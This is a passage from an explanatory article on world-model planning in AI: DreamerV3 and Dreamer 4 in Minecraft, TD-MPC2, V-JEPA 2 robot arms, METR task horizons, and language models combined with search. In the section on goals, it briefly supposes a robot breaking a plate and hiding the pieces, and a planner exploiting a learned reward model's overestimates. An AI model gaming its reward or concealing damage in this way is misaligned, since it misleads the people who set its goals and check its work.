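where r is the predicted reward, v the estimated value, c the prediction of whether the episode continues, γ = 0.997 the discount, and λ a number that sets how much the target relies on later steps. At the last imagined step, R is simply v. Training makes an action more likely if its R was higher than the value network expected. During real play, DreamerV3 draws its action from the policy without looking ahead, so it uses its model only for training.

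The best-known result is in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools in a large, randomly generated world. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 a fixed list of actions, in which crafting a tool is a single command, and sparse rewards for 12 items that lead up to the diamond. They also made blocks break faster, because a policy that draws its actions at random rarely holds down a button for hundreds of steps in a row. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, while none of the programs they compared it with found any. Training took nine days on one graphics processor.

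At 20 steps per second, 16 imagined steps cover only 0.8 seconds, so the value network has to estimate the rewards from nearly all of the 20 minutes. With a discount of 0.997 per step, a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of its value, and a reward 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. The rewards for the earlier items probably make the task learnable, since the program only has to get from one item to the next. The researchers did part of the long-term planning themselves by choosing those items.

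### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

DreamerV3 had to play Minecraft to learn it. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned instead from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It was also tested on a harder version of the task, with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

Training has three phases. First, a large video model learns to predict the next image from earlier images and actions. Next, the program learns to copy the players' actions and to predict rewards. Finally, it improves its policy by playing inside the video model, which is now fixed. A term in the loss keeps this policy close to the one that copied the players. Like MuZero's policy prior, this keeps the program near situations like those in the video model's training data.

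The developers also had to avoid a version of the bear-in-the-box problem. In half of the recordings for the copying phase, the player completed a relevant task. A video model trained on these successes would learn that attempts usually succeed, so the developers trained it only on an unselected sample.

The researchers tested each program in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table shows how often three of the programs obtained each item. All three learned from the same recordings. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model from Google.

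| Program | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies players, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Copies players, starting from the video model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Imagined practice made little difference for the stone pickaxe but a large difference for the iron pickaxe. The program obtained a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, which shows that the task is possible but not that the program can do it reliably.

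Dreamer 4 does not search when it acts either. The researchers give it an ordered list of 25 subgoals, such as mining 10 logs and then crafting 20 planks, with the diamond last. It therefore never has to work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues name automatic discovery of such goals as future work.

In another test, a person played inside the video model and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who walks away from a building for longer may find a different one on returning. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed by themselves. These inconsistencies would affect a planner that relied on the model for several minutes.

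The most promising result for open-world planning suggests that a model could learn much of how the world works from ordinary video, and the effects of its own actions from a much smaller set with action records. Most video has no such records. Hafner and colleagues hid the action records for all but 100 of 2,541 hours of video, and the model still reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another, where 0% is a model trained with no action records and 100% is one trained with all of them. In a second test, the model had action records for only one of the game's three regions. It still predicted the effects of actions in the other two with 76% and 80% of the full model's accuracy.

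### TD-MPC2 and planning at every step

TD-MPC2, the planner that repeatedly resamples action sequences, does search when it acts. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, score a sequence of length H as

γᴴ · Q(z_H, a_H) + Σ γʰ · R(z_h, a_h)

where the sum runs over steps h from 0 to H − 1. R is the predicted reward and Q is the estimated value of everything after the last step. H is small, often about three steps for planners of this kind. To limit overestimates, the program trains five versions of Q and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones for its training targets.

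Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings throughout, and it outperformed the earlier methods in all four groups of tasks. They also trained a single program on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 separately trained programs. Its score rose from 16.0 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. They conclude that performance does not appear to have leveled off, but the last increase in size was more than sixfold and added only 2.6 points.

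After 20,000 steps on each of 10 new tasks, a program already trained on 70 others scored about twice as high as one trained from scratch. But each new task still came with its own reward, and Hansen and colleagues expect that general ability would require several orders of magnitude more tasks than researchers have now.

TD-MPC2's model is deterministic, and its planner works only with continuous actions. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) explains that the planner optimizes over continuous action sequences. It does this by adjusting the mean and spread of a distribution over actions, and a set of keyboard keys has no meaningful mean. DreamerV3 doesn't optimize action sequences, so it isn't limited to continuous actions.

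*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), a successor to TD-MPC2, found that TD-MPC2's policy network performs worse alone than with planning, and trains the network to imitate the planner. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), another successor, plans only at some steps, because a robot's situation can change while it is choosing an action.

Another successor, Newt, trains one model on hundreds of tasks and takes task descriptions in ordinary language. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with MR.Q, which also learns to predict future latent states and rewards but doesn't use the predictions to plan. The paper's title attributes scalability to representation learning, which both methods share, so the benefit of a learned model may come partly from what the network learns by training to predict.

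### V-JEPA 2 and goals given as images

The systems described so far all learned from rewards in simulators or games. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, controlled real robot arms without learning from rewards. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on more than a million hours of video to predict latent representations of missing parts of a scene. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the latent state changes when the arm moves.

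A person gives the robot a picture of the result they want. The planner samples possible actions, predicts the latent state each would lead to, and ranks the actions by how close those states are to the latent state of the picture. It works much like TD-MPC2, except that it uses this distance instead of reward and value.

In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. V-JEPA 2 plans only a very short way ahead, so for a task such as picking up a cup and putting it elsewhere, people also supply pictures of the intermediate stages, which play the same role as the list of subgoals in Dreamer 4. The researchers also had to find a suitable position for the robot's camera by trial and error.

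### Why the planning horizon stays short

DreamerV3 imagines less than a second of Minecraft, and TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2 look only a few actions ahead. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the predicted reward k steps ahead can be off by up to e · k, because the model's errors accumulate, and the value estimate at the end can be off by up to δ. The total error of a plan with H steps is then at most

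E(H) = Σ γᵏ⁻¹ · e · k + γᴴ · δ

where the sum runs over k from 1 to H. Looking one step further changes this limit by γᴴ · [e · (H + 1) − (1 − γ) · δ]. It therefore helps only while the error in the next reward is smaller than (1 − γ) · δ.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 10, this threshold is 0.1. If e is 0.03, the best plan has three steps. If the model is ten times more accurate (e = 0.003), it has 33. Better models therefore allow longer plans, but a better value estimate makes them less necessary. The calculation assumes that errors grow steadily, whereas a model that does not retain what is behind the player can fail suddenly.

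Researchers have adjusted their systems to this tradeoff. According to *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the first TD-MPC started with a one-step horizon and lengthened it early in training, because errors in the untrained model would have dominated longer plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that even DreamerV3's imagined sequences may be too long.

Replanning after every action prevents many of these errors from building up. It does not help when an early action closes off a later option, as when an agent uses up the iron it needs for its next tool. A short-horizon planner can avoid that mistake only if its value estimate already reflects the loss of the later option.

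### Goals, actions and other people

Longer plans would still need a goal. In all four systems, people supplied it as a reward, a list of subgoals or a picture. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a reward could be any measure of task completion, including success labels, human preferences and the distance from a goal in a learned representation. They also warn that a badly specified reward can lead to outcomes that are hard to anticipate.

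Each of these substitutes leaves something out. A picture of a clean kitchen does not show whether the robot broke a plate and hid the pieces. A learned reward model adds another source of error, and a planner tends to choose the actions whose reward that model overestimates.

The problem of unlisted actions may be easier than the table suggests. At every step, Dreamer 4 chooses from about a billion combinations of 23 keys, each pressed or not, and 121 mouse movements. The action types are fixed, but a keyboard and a mouse are enough to do anything a person can do in Minecraft. The drawback is that the action sequences are long, with about 24,000 actions in 20 minutes of play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, note that Voyager, a language-model program that also plays Minecraft, obtains similarly advanced items by instead calling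 high-level commands that people had engineered for the game.

Planning around other people is harder. None of the four systems had to deal with someone with goals of their own, and Student of Games' guarantee covers only opponents whose interests are directly opposed. A delivery robot and a pedestrian meeting in a narrow corridor, for example, can pass easily if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. A robot that learned by playing against copies of itself might settle on keeping left, which would work perfectly in self-play but fail in a country where people keep right.

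The robot could learn from recordings which side people choose. But people also respond to the robot, and in a negotiation or in traffic they may learn to take advantage of a machine that always gives way. If the robot treated people as random events, it would miss this, and if it treated them as opponents, it would refuse cooperation that benefits both sides. Ataraxos played well in a cooperative card game and a team card game, so self-play can work outside two-player zero-sum games, but both games had fixed rules and a fast simulator.

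### Language-model agents

Language-model agents handle the first two of these problems differently. A user states the goal in words, and the agent acts by writing text, such as commands or code. It can combine a fixed set of symbols into new programs, so nobody has to list its actions in advance. The agent may compare several plans in its written reasoning before it acts. Most of these agents do this without an explicit search tree, visit counts or a separately trained model of the environment.

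The research organization METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

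METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest result is a lower bound. In March 2026, it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also notes that a 50% success rate is far too low for tasks where one failure is serious. The times measure how long a person would take, so they don't directly show how many steps ahead an agent plans.

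The comparison with DreamerV3 is therefore loose, but a program that handles tasks that take skilled people hours is clearly closer to open-world planning on a computer than one that needs 12 rewards to find a diamond. Computers also suit these agents because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, using the real machine as its simulator. It can often undo a mistake or work on a copy. A robot that drops a glass can do neither, so a learned model is more valuable for robots.

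### Joining language models to search

Several research groups have tried to combine the two approaches. The clearest success is in mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which trains a language-model-like network with AlphaZero's method. The network proposes proof steps, a tree search explores them, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, verifies every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that did not involve geometry, after people had translated them into Lean. It took days of computation for problems that contestants get hours to solve.

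AlphaProof samples its actions because nobody can list every possible proof step. But its search uses exact rules, as AlphaZero's did, so it is evidence for AlphaZero's approach rather than for learned models.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does much of its work without an exact checker. A small language model proposes solution steps, a second model scores them, and MCTS searches for a good sequence. After four rounds of training on solutions found this way, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems. The gain comes from the training and the search together. These problems also have known answers, so the researchers could tell which training solutions were correct.

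DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had less success, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists MCTS among its failed experiments. The company broke answers into parts and searched over them, but there were far more possible continuations than in chess, and it was hard to train a reliable value model. DeepSeek concluded that search can help a trained model when it is answering questions, but that improving a model through its own searches remains difficult. It trained the successful version with reinforcement learning on complete answers.

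In robotics, researchers are adding search to vision-language-action models, which are language models that also take in images and output robot movements. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists VLA-Reasoner and WorldPlanner, both from 2025. VLA-Reasoner adds MCTS to such a model at run time, and WorldPlanner uses MCTS and model predictive control with a learned visual model. Both are closer to MuZero than AlphaProof is, because a robot has no exact rules to search with.

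Dreamer 4's Minecraft test is a rare direct comparison between starting from a video model and starting from a vision-language model. When both learned to imitate the same players, the video model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes and the vision-language model in 11.2%, although the vision-language model had used much more computation and data in its earlier training. The test covers one game and agents that only imitated players, so it does not show how a modern language-model agent would do with the same controls.

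### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, the MuZero line of work leads to open-world planning. Specific changes to the method have removed each assumption about the game, and EfficientZero V2 shows that two of these changes can work together. TD-MPC2 uses one model to plan for many simulated bodies, V-JEPA 2 planned for real robot arms in rooms that were not in its training data, and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings with few action labels. On this reading, the remaining work is mostly to build better models and plan over longer horizons.

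The last three columns of the table are a problem for this reading. Even a perfectly accurate model does not supply a goal. The systems that came closest to open settings also moved away from MuZero's tree search, though they kept the learned model. Both Dreamer programs dropped search when choosing actions, while TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2 replaced the tree with short sequences of actions.

On the other reading, language-model agents have bypassed the MuZero line of work. They take goals in words, write their own actions and already do long tasks, mostly without a search tree or a separate model. DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up. Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helps MuZero mostly during learning, which also supports this reading, since a language model can get much of that benefit from reinforcement learning on whole attempts.

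The second reading fits the evidence better for work on computers. The case for it is weaker for physical machines, which cannot easily try an action and undo it. Robots also have to act within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for long written reasoning. They still use short planning in a learned model, and a language model could plausibly choose the subgoals for a planner to carry out. People supplied those subgoals by hand to Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2. Using a language model would also widen the planner's scope, because its goals would no longer come from a fixed list.
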